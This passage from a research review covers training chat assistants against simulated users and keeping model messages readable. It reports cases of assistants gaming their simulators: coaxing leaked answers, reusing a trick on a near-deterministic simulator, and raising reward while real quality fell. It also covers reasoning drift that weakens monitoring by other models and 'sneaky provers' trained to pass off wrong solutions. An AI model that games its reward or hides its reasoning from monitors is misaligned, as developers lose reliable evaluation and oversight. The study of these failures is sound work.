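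These conventions came from people, who use shared associations to shorten descriptions. A model's shorthand may rest on associations that people lack. In the experiment by Jones and colleagues described at the start, even after fifty rounds together, mixed pairs of a model and a person did much worse than pairs of models. Someone who had not taken part in those rounds would have even less basis for understanding the messages.

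How much the shorthand matters depends on where the system stores it. Vaduguru and colleagues' model keeps it in the record of the current conversation, and the model's parameters do not change during a game. The record is empty for a new user, so the model can start again with full descriptions, as people do when they talk to someone new.

If a developer instead updates the parameters on one person's conversations, the shorthand can carry over to everyone who uses the system afterwards. A group of regular players can have the same effect on a smaller scale. Gul and Artzi used the same pool of workers in all four rounds, and point out that their experiment therefore could not show what happens when new people join. A developer could measure that by keeping some players out of every training round, as with held-out partners.

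## Training language models against simulated users

Training a chat assistant takes far more conversations than people can supply. Many developers have therefore gone back to the approach of the 2017 negotiator, in which a frozen model plays the person. That model is now a large language model, and the conversations are about tasks such as changing a flight or drafting a blog post.

### The training loop

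In *UserRL*, Qian, Liu and colleagues (2025) built eight environments for training language models against simulated users. In one, the assistant guesses what the user is thinking of. In another, it books a trip and has to find out what the user prefers.

1. Give the simulated user a task, including facts that the assistant can't see.
2. Let the assistant and the simulated user take turns, for up to 16 turns.
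3. Score the conversation with fixed rules, for example by checking the guess.
4. Run the same task eight times and compare the scores.
5. Update the assistant and leave the simulated user unchanged.

The comparison in step 4 comes from an algorithm called GRPO. A conversation with score R gets the credit

A = (R − μ) / σ

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the eight scores. If two of the eight conversations score 1 and the others 0, then μ = 0.25 and σ = 0.43, so each success gets a credit of 1.73 and each failure −0.58. Unlike the 2017 negotiator's credit, GRPO compares attempts at the same task, so a hard task doesn't count against the assistant.

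Qian and colleagues used Qwen3-32B as the simulated user in training and GPT-4o in testing. Their best assistant, with 8 billion parameters, averaged 0.57 across the eight environments, against 0.47 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.44 for GPT-4o. As with the smaller agents in earlier sections, the assistants had to learn by imitation first. Those that skipped supervised training on conversations between two copies of GPT-4o stopped improving early.

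### Building a simulated user

The quickest way to build a simulated user is to instruct an ordinary assistant model to act as one, which requires no human data. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (Suh, Raj and colleagues, 2026) calls this the most widely adopted approach.

A developer with recorded chats can instead fine-tune a model to predict what the human wrote next. This simulator is an imitation model trained on the user's side of the conversation. *Flipping the Dialogue* (2025) reports that models trained this way resemble real users more closely than assistants told to play them. The simulator usually also gets a short summary of what the user wants, so the developer can choose the task.

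Reinforcement learning can then improve a simulator's imitation of users. In *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had a judge model score how hard it was to tell a simulated message from one the real user could have written, and used that score as the reward.

In *MIMESIS*, Phan, Huynh and colleagues (2026) combined the two kinds of training. They first fine-tuned models of 4 and 9 billion parameters on human conversations. They then added data in which people had recorded why they sent each message and what they thought of the replies, which taught the simulator to write a private thought before each message. Finally, they used reinforcement learning on several tasks. One task rewarded 13 behaviours found in real conversations, such as keeping a requirement hidden, changing the requirements gradually, or not answering a clarifying question. The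 simulator lost reward if it described the behaviour instead of acting it out.

### How off-the-shelf simulators differ from people

The largest comparison of simulated users with people used τ-bench, a test in which an AI agent handles customer service for an airline and a shop, and a language model normally plays the customer. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people play the customer in the same 165 tasks, with GPT-5.2 as the agent, and compared these people with 31 simulators. The table shows how people's messages differed from those of GPT-4o playing the customer.

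| Share of customer messages that | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Were short | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| Used polite wording | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| Expressed uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| Switched to a different approach | 8.4% | 19.1% |

Simulators also tended to give their name, email address and order number at once, whereas a person might only say that they need help with a return. The agent completed 63.6% of tasks with people and up to 77.8% with simulators. More capable models did not reliably simulate customers more realistically. When Zhou and colleagues tried to fix the differences between simulators and people by describing them in GPT-5-mini's instructions, its overall resemblance to people on 50 tasks fell from 70.9 to 64.6 on a 100-point index, because correcting some habits made others worse.

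Phan and colleagues report a wider gap between simulated and human customers on the same benchmark. With GPT-5.5 as the agent, the success rate was between 82.4% and 84.4% when three leading commercial models played the customer, and 63.6% when people did. But the human figure is identical to the one Zhou and colleagues measured with GPT-5.2. If it comes from those earlier conversations, part of the wider gap is due to GPT-5.5 being a better agent.

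The people in these tests were also acting out a written scenario, with no real refund at stake, so real customers may be even less patient.

The benchmark's automatic score, which checks whether the shop's or airline's database ends up in the expected state, also often disagreed with people's judgments. People judged 70.6% of the conversations that failed this check to be successful, and a third of those that passed it to be unsuccessful or only partly successful. An assistant trained on such a score can improve its score without its users noticing any benefit.

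### How an assistant exploits its simulator

Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL*, prove a limit on how far results with a simulator can differ from results with people:

|J_real − J_sim| ≤ R_max Σ (H − i) δᵢ

Here J is the assistant's average total reward, R_max is the largest possible reward per turn, and H is the number of turns, numbered from i = 0. δᵢ measures how much the simulator's reply at turn i differs from a person's, from 0 for identical behaviour to 2 for no overlap. Early differences count more because the rest of the conversation builds on them. If δ is 0.05 at every turn, the limit is 0.75 R_max for five turns and 2.75 R_max for ten.

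The real gap may be much smaller than this limit. The quadratic growth also assumes a reward at every turn. In the accompanying experiments, the reward comes only at the end, so the same reasoning gives a limit that grows linearly with the length of the conversation.

The formula treats the simulator's errors as fixed, but training steers the assistant towards those that raise its reward. If an assistant proposes a bad edit to a document, a person would object, but a simulator that agrees too readily may praise the edit, so the assistant never learns to fix it. Wang, Yuan and colleagues trained an editing assistant with such a simulator, an ordinary model instructed to play the user. After training, the final documents' similarity to the target text fell from 32.2 to 26.1, while the amount of text generated rose from about 2,500 tokens to 4,000. With a simulator fine-tuned on example conversations,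 the similarity was 34.6 and the length about 2,300 tokens.

In a mathematics tutoring task, accuracy rose from 82.3% before training to 89.3% with the prompted simulator and 91.5% with the fine-tuned one. The difference between the two simulators is small compared with the variation between training runs. The researchers describe the fine-tuning as aligning the simulator with human behaviour, but the example conversations came from a larger model, Qwen3-235B, playing the user. The experiment therefore shows that a better simulator helps, but provides little evidence about the effect of using human data.

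These simulators could also see the correct answer, which they needed to give useful feedback. *EAU* (2026) lists leaked answers among the common faults of simulated users. An assistant can then earn its reward by getting the simulator to reveal the answer, which won't work with a person who doesn't know it.

A predictable simulator is easier to exploit. *LOGIGEN* (2026) describes two assistants trained with DeepSeek-V3.2 as the simulated user. The simulator ran at a different temperature for each assistant, which changed how random its word choices were. The assistant whose simulator ran at 0.1, close to deterministic, earned higher rewards sooner, but its performance deteriorated when other models played the user. The assistant whose simulator ran at 1.0 maintained its performance. The low-temperature simulator gave nearly the same reply each time, so the assistant could keep using a trick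 that had worked once.

### Tests with people

Suh and colleagues most directly tested whether the choice of simulator matters to real users. They trained copies of a small assistant, Qwen2.5-3B, changing only the simulated user. Three simulators were Qwen2.5-14B with different instructions. A fourth was Qwen2.5-14B fine-tuned on the human side of WildChat, a collection of conversations between people and OpenAI's chatbots. Two judge models scored each conversation to provide the reward.

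Then 283 people each wrote a blog post, a story or a personal statement with two of the assistants side by side. At every turn they picked the better reply, and the conversation continued from it. The middle columns of the table come from two automatic tests. In one, three other judge models compared how the assistants replied to real users' requests. In the other, the assistants talked to a held-out simulator that had learned from later human conversations, and the training judges scored the assistants from 0 to 100.

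| Simulated user in training | Wins against the original assistant, according to judge models | Score with the held-out simulator | Wins against the original assistant, according to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original assistant) | – | 61.1 | – |
| Prompted | 55.4% | 73.0 | 50.6% |
| Prompted, with a real user's first message | 59.9% | 74.7 | Not tested |
| Prompted, with varied personas | 61.3% | 76.8 | Not tested |
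| Fine-tuned on human messages | 68.4% | 82.8 | 58.1% |

People preferred the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator, and the gain was larger than its margin of error of about 4 points. They saw no difference between the original assistant and the one trained with a prompted simulator, although that assistant's reward had gone up during training.

The held-out simulator ranked the assistants correctly but overstated their improvement. It showed a 12-point gain for the assistant trained with the prompted simulator, but this gain did not appear with people. Part of the reason may be that the judges had also supplied the training reward, so the assistant had already adapted to their preferences.

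A larger simulator helped only when it was fine-tuned on data from people. The assistant trained with a fine-tuned simulator of 32 billion parameters beat the original in 75.0% of the automatic comparisons. Using a larger model as the prompted simulator made no significant difference. Suh and colleagues suggest that a stronger model writes more fluently but no more like a user.

Qian and colleagues tested their assistants in two guessing games, and the assistants did better with people than with GPT-4o, the simulated user. In the game where the assistant guesses what the user has in mind, the 8-billion-parameter assistant succeeded 56% of the time with GPT-4o and 78% of the time with people. GPT-4o mostly answered "yes", "no" or "maybe", while people volunteered hints. The 22-point gain is barely larger than its margin of error of about 20 points, because there were only 41 puzzles. The test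 didn't include an untrained assistant, so it's unclear how much of the success came from training.

Whether a simulator is too easy or too hard depends on the task. In customer service, people held back information that simulators supplied at once. In a game, people wanted the assistant to win.

### Tests with unfamiliar simulators

The result for *MIMESIS* comes entirely from simulated users. Phan and colleagues froze their 9-billion-parameter simulator and used it to train an assistant in five of the eight *UserRL* environments, keeping the other three for testing. They trained another assistant the same way with GPT-5.5 as the user. They then tested both assistants with nine other models as the user, five general models and four built as simulators. The table gives the assistants' average scores within each group.

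| Simulated user in testing | Trained with GPT-5.5 | Trained with MIMESIS | Trained with MIMESIS and coaching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five general models | 26.0 | 29.4 | 30.8 |
| Four purpose-built simulators | 26.2 | 29.7 | 31.4 |
| All nine | 26.1 | 29.5 | 31.1 |

The assistant trained with MIMESIS did better with all nine test users, by 1.5 to 4.6 points. The gain was the same with general models as with purpose-built simulators, so it doesn't depend on the test user being built similarly. But all nine comparisons used the same trained assistants, so they can't show how much the result would vary if the training were repeated.

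The coaching in the last column uses the simulator's private thoughts. After a conversation, another model reads what the simulated user thought of a reply and writes a short note on how to improve it. The training then checks how the note changes the probability that the assistant gives to each token it wrote. If the log probability changes by Δ, the token gets the weight

g = 1 / (1 + e^(−βΔ))

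With β = 1, a token that the note makes more likely by Δ = 1 gets a weight of 0.73, and one that it makes less likely by the same amount gets 0.27. Tokens that fit the advice are therefore reinforced more strongly. The assistant never sees the notes when it is in use. The simulator generates the thoughts, so the quality of the coaching is limited by how well the simulator imitates what users think.

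Naous, Boutilier and colleagues (2026), in *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback*, also used the simulator to supply the reward. Before each message, their simulator writes a thought, a rating from 1 to 5 and a few other judgements of the assistant's last reply. They trained it on WildChat conversations in which Gemini 3.1 Pro had filled in what the user probably thought. On conversations that people had rated, the ratings from a 12-billion-parameter version had a correlation of 0.40 with the human ratings, compared with 0.30 for a prompted model of the same size.

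They then trained a small assistant with a 4-billion-parameter version and tested it on real users' requests, with a judge model checking each reply against a list of requirements. Training raised the share of requirements met from 28.8% to 41.4%. Other combinations of simulator and reward gave between 39.8% and 41.1%, so most of the differences between combinations are no larger than the variation between repeated tests. The clear benefit was that leaving out the separate judge model cut the computation by more than half. But a single frozen model now acts as both partner and judge, so if the assistant finds a weakness in it, nothing else corrects the reward.

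Neither study tested the trained assistants with people. Suh and colleagues' experiment supports the general claim that simulators trained on human data make better partners. It also shows that a gain of several points with an unfamiliar simulator can disappear when people replace the simulator.

### One simulated user or many

Giving simulated users varied personas is the counterpart of training with a partner population, and the evidence for it is mixed. In the experiment by Suh and colleagues, adding descriptions such as "be impatient" to the simulator's prompt raised the assistant's score with the held-out simulator by 2 points over the version that started from a real user's first message. When judge models compared the two assistants directly, the one trained with personas won 51.0% of the time, which is no better than chance. The assistant trained with a single fine-tuned simulator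 beat both.

Personas may work better if they are shaped by human data. *Beyond Cooperative Simulators* (2026) describes a program that writes personas for a given task, and a search procedure that repeatedly rewrites the program. The search favours personas whose messages resemble those of real customers and cover the range of their behaviour. In a blind test, people judged the resulting simulated customers to be human 80.4% of the time, compared with 80.0% for real people and 46.5% for the default simulator.

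The researchers used supervised learning, without a reward, to fine-tune two copies of an agent on successful customer-service conversations. One copy trained on conversations with the default simulator only, and the other on a mix that included the personas. In 239 live chats with 36 people, the agent trained with personas completed 36.4% of tasks and the other 29.5%. If the chats were divided evenly, that difference is well within its margin of error of about 12 points. The agent trained with personas took unwanted actions in 10.2% of chats, compared with 18.6% for the other, a difference close to its margin of error. When the researchers compared like tasks, the odds of success were about twice as high for the agent trained with personas.

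Training with more partners can also make an agent worse. In the telephone sales experiment described earlier, a seller trained with three fixed simulated customers did much worse than one trained with a single customer.

### Did the wording stay readable?

These studies measured task success, preferences and ratings. None measured language drift or asked new readers whether they understood the assistant's messages, so the evidence on whether people can understand them is indirect.

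The guessing games provide some of the best evidence that people could understand the assistants. A person has to understand the assistant's questions to answer them usefully, and the assistants did well. Qian and colleagues left out the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model, so the reward did not directly constrain the wording. In the writing test by Suh and colleagues, people held at least five turns of conversation with each assistant and explained their choices. They understood the text, and their complaints were about style. They often found that the assistant trained with a prompted simulator was stiff and used too many bullet points, and some thought the one trained with the fine-tuned simulator was too long or too literary.

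The models' long pretraining on human text and the frozen partner probably both helped keep messages understandable. But a simulator can read messages that people can't, as language models did with the compressed documents described earlier. A reward for short messages could push an assistant toward such messages, and training with a simulated user would not discourage them.

### When the simulated user learns too

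As an assistant changes, it starts to give replies unlike any in the user simulator's training data. Suh and colleagues name this as a limitation of their method and suggest retraining the simulator from time to time.

*EAU* automates something similar. While the assistant is trained with reinforcement learning, a second AI agent looks at the results and edits the simulated user, the environment and the training settings. The simulated user earns no reward, so it has no incentive to develop a private code with the assistant.

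In the telephone sales experiment, both the seller and the customer learned by reinforcement. When the researchers removed the stored versions and the customer's slower updates, the seller's speech deteriorated into templates.

Language models that learn together in a game can lose their language faster. *Training Language Models for Social Deduction with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a game in which a crew discusses which of its members is an impostor and then votes. A term in the training objective kept the models close to natural language. When the researchers gave this term too little weight, every model began to produce random tokens within a few iterations and stopped improving. When all the crew members trained at the same time, they learned to stay silent and vote against whoever spoke, and only the impostor did. This rule won nearly every game in the first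 round of self-play, but it would fail as soon as the impostor knew it or one crew member didn't.

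## What understandable messages cost, and how to choose a method

Keeping messages understandable can make an agent less successful with its training partner, which lowers its reward. It can also require computation for extra partners and the text they generate, and people's time for recordings, training games and tests.

For an agent meant to communicate with people, even a much lower score with the training partner can be acceptable. In the Abstract Scenes game, the noisy-channel reranker scored 15 points lower with its joint listener than the speaker that had learned without human language, but 36 points higher with people.

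### A budget for human time

Lewis and colleagues paid workers $0.15 per conversation, plus a $0.05 bonus for a maximal score. At that rate, replacing the frozen model with people for all 4,086 training conversations would have cost about $613, or $817 if everyone had earned the bonus. The recordings probably cost more, since 5,808 conversations at $0.15 for each of the two players come to $1,742.

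The 2017 rate is low. If a conversation takes two minutes and the developer pays $15 an hour, each one costs $0.50.

| Conversations | At $0.15 each | At $0.50 each | Time at two minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400, enough for one test | $60 | $200 | 13 hours |
| 4,086, the negotiator's training | $613 | $2,043 | 136 hours |
| 1 million | $150,000 | $500,000 | 33,000 hours |
| 5.3 million, one large reasoning model | $800,000 | $2.7 million | 177,000 hours |

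The last row uses the training run of DeepSeek-R1-Zero, described in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). The run had 10,400 steps with 512 outputs each, and the computation cost about $202,000 at $2 per GPU hour. Even at $0.15 per output, human judges would have cost about four times as much. The developers avoided this cost by having a program check the answers to maths problems, but that isn't possible for tasks that only people can judge.

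Training with people can also be slow. If the negotiator had updated after every conversation with a person, 4,086 two-minute conversations would have taken almost six days without a break. Training in rounds avoids this because many people can talk to the same unchanged model at once.

### Does limiting drift limit reward?

Sullivan and Koller prove that it does, for a model that writes out its reasoning and earns a reward for correct answers. Written as a formula, their measure of a model π's drift is

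LD(π) = E [ Σ P(z, y | x) log ( P(z, y | x) / π(z, y | x) ) ]

where x is a question, z the reasoning and y the answer. P is the probability that a person would write this reasoning and answer, the sum runs over all possible texts, and E averages over questions. Drift is zero if the model writes exactly as people do and infinite if it never produces some text that a person might write.

The theorem is that any limit on drift can be loosened enough for the best possible model to earn more reward. The proof has three steps.

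1. The model with the highest reward always gives the most probable correct answer. People sometimes give other answers, so this model's drift is infinite.
2. Take the best model within some finite limit and mix it with the perfect one, so that a small share of outputs come from the perfect model. The mixture's reward is a weighted average of the two, so it is higher than the first model's.
3. The first model was already the best within the limit, so the mixture must lie outside it. Its drift is still finite.

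The proof works even if the wording never changes. As an invented example, suppose people answer a question correctly 70% of the time. A model copies human solutions word for word but picks those with the right answer more often. If its accuracy is *a*, its drift is

0.7 log(0.7 / *a*) + 0.3 log(0.3 / (1 − *a*))

| Accuracy | Drift |
|---|---|
| 70% | 0 |
| 90% | 0.15 |
| 99% | 0.78 |
| 99.9% | 1.46 |
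| 100% | infinite |

Every solution this model writes is one that a person wrote, and people could easily read any of them. Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that the drift can come entirely from the answers, but they still count it as language drift. They argue that if a model reasons as people do on a task that people usually get wrong, and then gives the right answer, its reasoning must have taken on a new meaning. But the model could also write correct reasoning in plain English, and its drift would be high because few people would have produced that reasoning, even though many could follow it.

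As Sullivan and Koller note, the theorem also doesn't establish how steep the trade-off is. In the invented example it is very gentle, because raising accuracy from 70% to 99% takes a drift of only 0.78. For comparison, the negotiator's perplexity on human messages rose from 5.47 to 5.86 after reinforcement learning, which adds log(5.86/5.47) = 0.07 to the drift per word. At that rate, the drift over a 200-word solution would be about 14. A developer could therefore keep drift low and lose almost no reward, at least on a task where people already write good solutions.

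### The experiments on drift

Sullivan and Koller trained three small language models on school maths problems, once by reinforcement learning and once by supervised learning on written solutions, with five runs of each. To estimate drift, they had three other models read the beginning of a solution, without the question, and guess which answer it would reach. This is similar to the test used by Roytburg and colleagues, in which a weaker model continues an unfinished piece of reasoning. In a second test, the readers were models from the other runs of the same kind.

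The legibility columns show the area between the two training methods' curves. A negative number means the text was harder to follow after reinforcement learning.

| Model | Accuracy, reinforcement learning | Accuracy, supervised learning | Difference in legibility to other models | Difference in legibility between runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters | 23% | 32% | −0.24 | −0.17 |
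| Gemma 3, 1 billion | 12% | 24% | −0.17 | −0.09 |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 79% | 63% | +0.02 | +0.56 |

For Llama and Gemma, reinforcement learning made the reasoning harder to follow, both for other models and for models from sister runs. The effect remained when the researchers compared versions with similar accuracy, so weaker maths doesn't fully explain it. A model may therefore monitor another's reasoning poorly even when both were trained on the same data.

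Qwen showed no such loss. Before training, its first answer was right on 41% of problems and its last answer on another 20%, but it then wrote new questions. Sullivan and Koller conclude that it mainly had to learn to stop, whereas the other two models had to learn new behaviour and changed their language while doing so. This explanation is plausible, but three models are too few to establish it.

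After reinforcement learning, Llama and Gemma became less accurate and less legible, while Qwen became more accurate without becoming harder to read, so none of the three models gained accuracy at the expense of legibility. The readers were also models, so these results don't measure how well people would understand the text. Sullivan and Koller say they have not yet tested the trade-off theorem experimentally.

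### Solutions that a weaker model can check

The clearest measured loss from keeping messages understandable comes from work on prover-verifier games. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, first trained a model on school maths with a reward for correct answers alone. Its solutions grew longer, solved each problem in several ways and later became largely unintelligible, though the answers were still right. According to OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), people with limited time made nearly twice as many errors judging these solutions as judging less optimised ones.

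The remedy uses a large model as the prover and a verifier that took about a thousandth as much computation to pretrain. Each round has two phases.

1. Train the verifier to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones. Its examples come from the starting model and from the provers of all earlier rounds.
2. Train the prover in two roles. As the helpful prover, it earns reward for correct solutions that convince the verifier. As the sneaky prover, it earns reward for incorrect ones that do.

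The sneaky prover finds the verifier's weaknesses, and the next verifier, unlike a frozen listener, learns from them. In the main results, sneaky provers needed more and more steps to find a convincing wrong solution.

The reward may explain why accuracy suffers. The verifier scores a batch of solutions to the same problem, and the average is subtracted from each score. A helpful solution that scores above average earns the difference if it is correct and loses the same amount if it is wrong. Every solution at or below the average gets −1, whether or not it is correct. The prover therefore learns to avoid correct solutions that the verifier scores low.

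Seventy-five people then made 15,983 judgements of solutions, with 45 seconds for each, which adds up to at most 200 hours. By the end of training, they judged the helpful prover's solutions as accurately as those of the starting model, which had learned from human-written maths. OpenAI reports that the prover gained half as much accuracy as a model trained only for correctness. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) gives accuracies of 60% for the prover and 80% for the model trained only for correctness, which would place the starting model near 40%.

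A verifier with a ten-thousandth of the prover's pretraining computation made training unstable, and one as large as the prover led to accurate but poorly legible solutions. The method also needs problems with known answers. The helpful and sneaky provers are one network with different instructions, so the training also produces a model that can write convincing wrong solutions. In a pilot study with design flaws, people became worse at spotting wrong solutions as the rounds went on.

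Kirchner and colleagues suspected that the accuracy loss they measured was larger than necessary, because the prover had to solve the problem and explain it in the same text. Kim and Lee separated the two jobs. A solver learned to get the right answer, and then a translator learned to rewrite its solution in a form a verifier could check, without changing the answer.

| Model | Accuracy on 1,024 test problems |
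|---|---|
| Starting model | 9.6% |
| Solver | 57.0% |
| Solver with translator | 56.9% |
| Ordinary prover-verifier game | 22.3% |

Accuracy was almost unchanged, but the method required a second model and a second text for every problem. The ordinary game did much worse here than in the original study, and Kim and Lee suggest that the lack of a separate reasoning stage may have contributed. They ran no test with people, so we don't know whether the translations are easier to check than the solver's own text. A translation also doesn't show how the solver reached its answer, so it can help a reader check the result but is much less useful for detecting misbehaviour in the reasoning.

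A group of listeners can replace the verifier. In *Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution*, Sivakumaran, Yu and colleagues (2026) cut each piece of reasoning off at a quarter, half and three quarters of its length. Three different listener models continued it from each point, and the speaker earned reward whenever a continuation reached the speaker's own answer. If each continuation is as long as the part removed, the listeners write 4.5 times as much text as the speaker. This extra text is generated only in training.

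| Training | Qwen3-14B, average accuracy | Phi-4, average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 51.3% | 51.5% |
| Listener reward only | 48.1% | 49.3% |
| Correct answers only | 54.0% | 54.6% |
| Listener reward, then supervised learning on answers | 53.0% | 53.0% |

The averages cover four reasoning tests. Training with the listener reward alone lowered scores by 2 to 3 points compared with the original model. When supervised learning on only the final answers was added, the models scored 1.0 and 1.6 points below those trained for correctness. The method also raised clarity ratings, but these were the kind that Emmons and colleagues collected from a language model.

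### What a language penalty costs

A less demanding remedy adds a term to the reward that favours human-like text. Lazaridou and colleagues trained three of their speakers, all with joint listeners, using a weaker and a stronger version of this term.

| Speaker | Joint listener, weaker term | Joint listener, stronger term | People, weaker term | People, stronger term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned | 82% | 79% | 62% | 69% |
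| Multi-task | 94% | 90% | 71% | 69% |
| Simple reranker | 92% | 91% | 81% | 78% |

For the fine-tuned speaker and the simple reranker, the weaker version had no term at all. The stronger term lowered success with the joint listener in every case, by 1 to 4 points. Success with people rose only for the fine-tuned speaker, by slightly more than the margin of error. Without the term, that speaker's messages had become ungrammatical, so it had the most room to improve.

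DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which was trained by reinforcement learning without a supervised stage, sometimes mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning. For DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek added a reward that targeted only this problem. The reward equaled the share of words in the target language, so a 1,000-word text with 50 words in another language would receive 0.95.

They tested the term on a smaller model with 7 billion parameters. Without it, the model's use of one language declined steadily during training. With it, the language stayed stable, performance in maths was about the same, and performance in coding fell slightly. Sullivan and Koller cite the decline in single-language use as consistent with their theorem, but they also note that bilingual people mix languages, so mixing may not be drift. The term has little effect on performance, but it also gives little protection, because a private code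 made of English words would still get a perfect score.

### The methods side by side

The table collects results from all the methods. A dagger marks rows whose two scores come from different tests, so the gap between those scores is not meaningful. Only the first five rows can be compared with one another, because they use the same game and the same kind of human test.

| Method | Study | With the training partner | With people | Resources |
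|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint training without human language | Lazaridou and colleagues | 98% | 50% | No human data |
| Joint training, reward changes the captioner | Lazaridou and colleagues | 94% | 71% | Human captions |
| Frozen listener, reward changes the captioner | Lazaridou and colleagues | 80% | 68% | Human captions, one pretrained listener |
| Joint training, reward only picks among drafts | Lazaridou and colleagues | 83% | 86% | Human captions |
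| Frozen listener, reward only picks among drafts | Lazaridou and colleagues | 88% | 87% | Human captions, one pretrained listener |
| Frozen negotiating partner | Lewis and colleagues | 7.1 of 10 points | 4.3 of 10 points | 5,808 human conversations |
| Ensemble of frozen listeners | Wang, White and colleagues | Close to success with new listeners | Not measured | Up to 30 listeners |
| Frozen image-text model † | Dessì, Bevilacqua and colleagues | 94.4%, 100 random images | 47.6%, ten similar images | Two large pretrained models |
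| Several learning partners | Agarwal and colleagues | Guesses stable over ten rounds | Not measured; people only ranked the text | About 82,000 human conversations |
| Growing buffer of past agents | Gupta and colleagues | Close to success with other runs | Best of the methods compared | 5,000 captions, up to 400 stored agents |
| People as listeners | Gul and Artzi | People were the partner | 78.1% | 104 recorded games, at least 3,500 games with people per role |
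| People as followers | Kojima and colleagues | People were the partner | 79.3% | 7,147 recorded examples, 27,031 instructions |
| Simulated user fine-tuned on human messages † | Suh and colleagues | 82.8 of 100, held-out simulator | Preferred to the original in 58.1% of choices | Recorded chats, a simulator, two judge models |
| Prover-verifier game † | Kirchner and colleagues | 60% correct answers | Judged as accurately as the starting model's text | Known answers, a small verifier |
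| Solver with translator | Kim and Lee | 56.9% correct answers | Not measured | Known answers, a verifier, a second model |

No study ran the main methods on the same task with the same budget, so the table can't show, for example, whether 3,500 games with people would be better used for training or for a larger set of recordings.

### Choosing a method

The choice depends mainly on the human data a developer has, how much time people can give, and who will read the messages.

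1. Start with the imitation model and test it with people before adding any reward. A test with 400 judgements costs about $200 at $0.50 each. If people do almost as well with this model as with each other, further training has little to offer and may cause drift.

2. If there are no human data and no pretrained model that writes the readers' language, collect recordings first. The tangram system needed only 104 recorded games, but it started from a large pretrained model.

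3. If an existing model already drafts suitable messages, leave it unchanged and let the reward pick among its drafts. If good drafts are rare, train the model itself and mix in supervised updates on human data throughout.

4. If people can only test the agent, train it against several frozen partners that learned from separate data, and keep others for testing. For a chat assistant, fine-tune the simulated user on real users' messages. For bargaining, use a partner that refuses bad offers. Save the human hours for comparing two or three finished versions.

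5. If people can also give a few hundred short corrections, use them to repair the frozen partner where the agent exploits it. If they can play thousands of games, train in rounds and add their own descriptions to the speaker's examples. Bring the original model back in the last round to measure how much the players have adapted.

6. If strangers must understand the messages, recruit new people for the final test and avoid training on shorthand from long games with the same players. If one person will work with the agent for months, shorthand is useful, but it should stay in that person's conversation record and out of the shared parameters.

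7. If readers have to check an answer instead of acting on a message, train a solver for accuracy and a translator for clarity, then time people as they look for errors. Keep the solver's own reasoning if anyone needs to monitor how it works.

8. Compare the result with the score from the first step. If people's gain is within the margin of error, keep the imitation model, however much the score with the training partner has risen.
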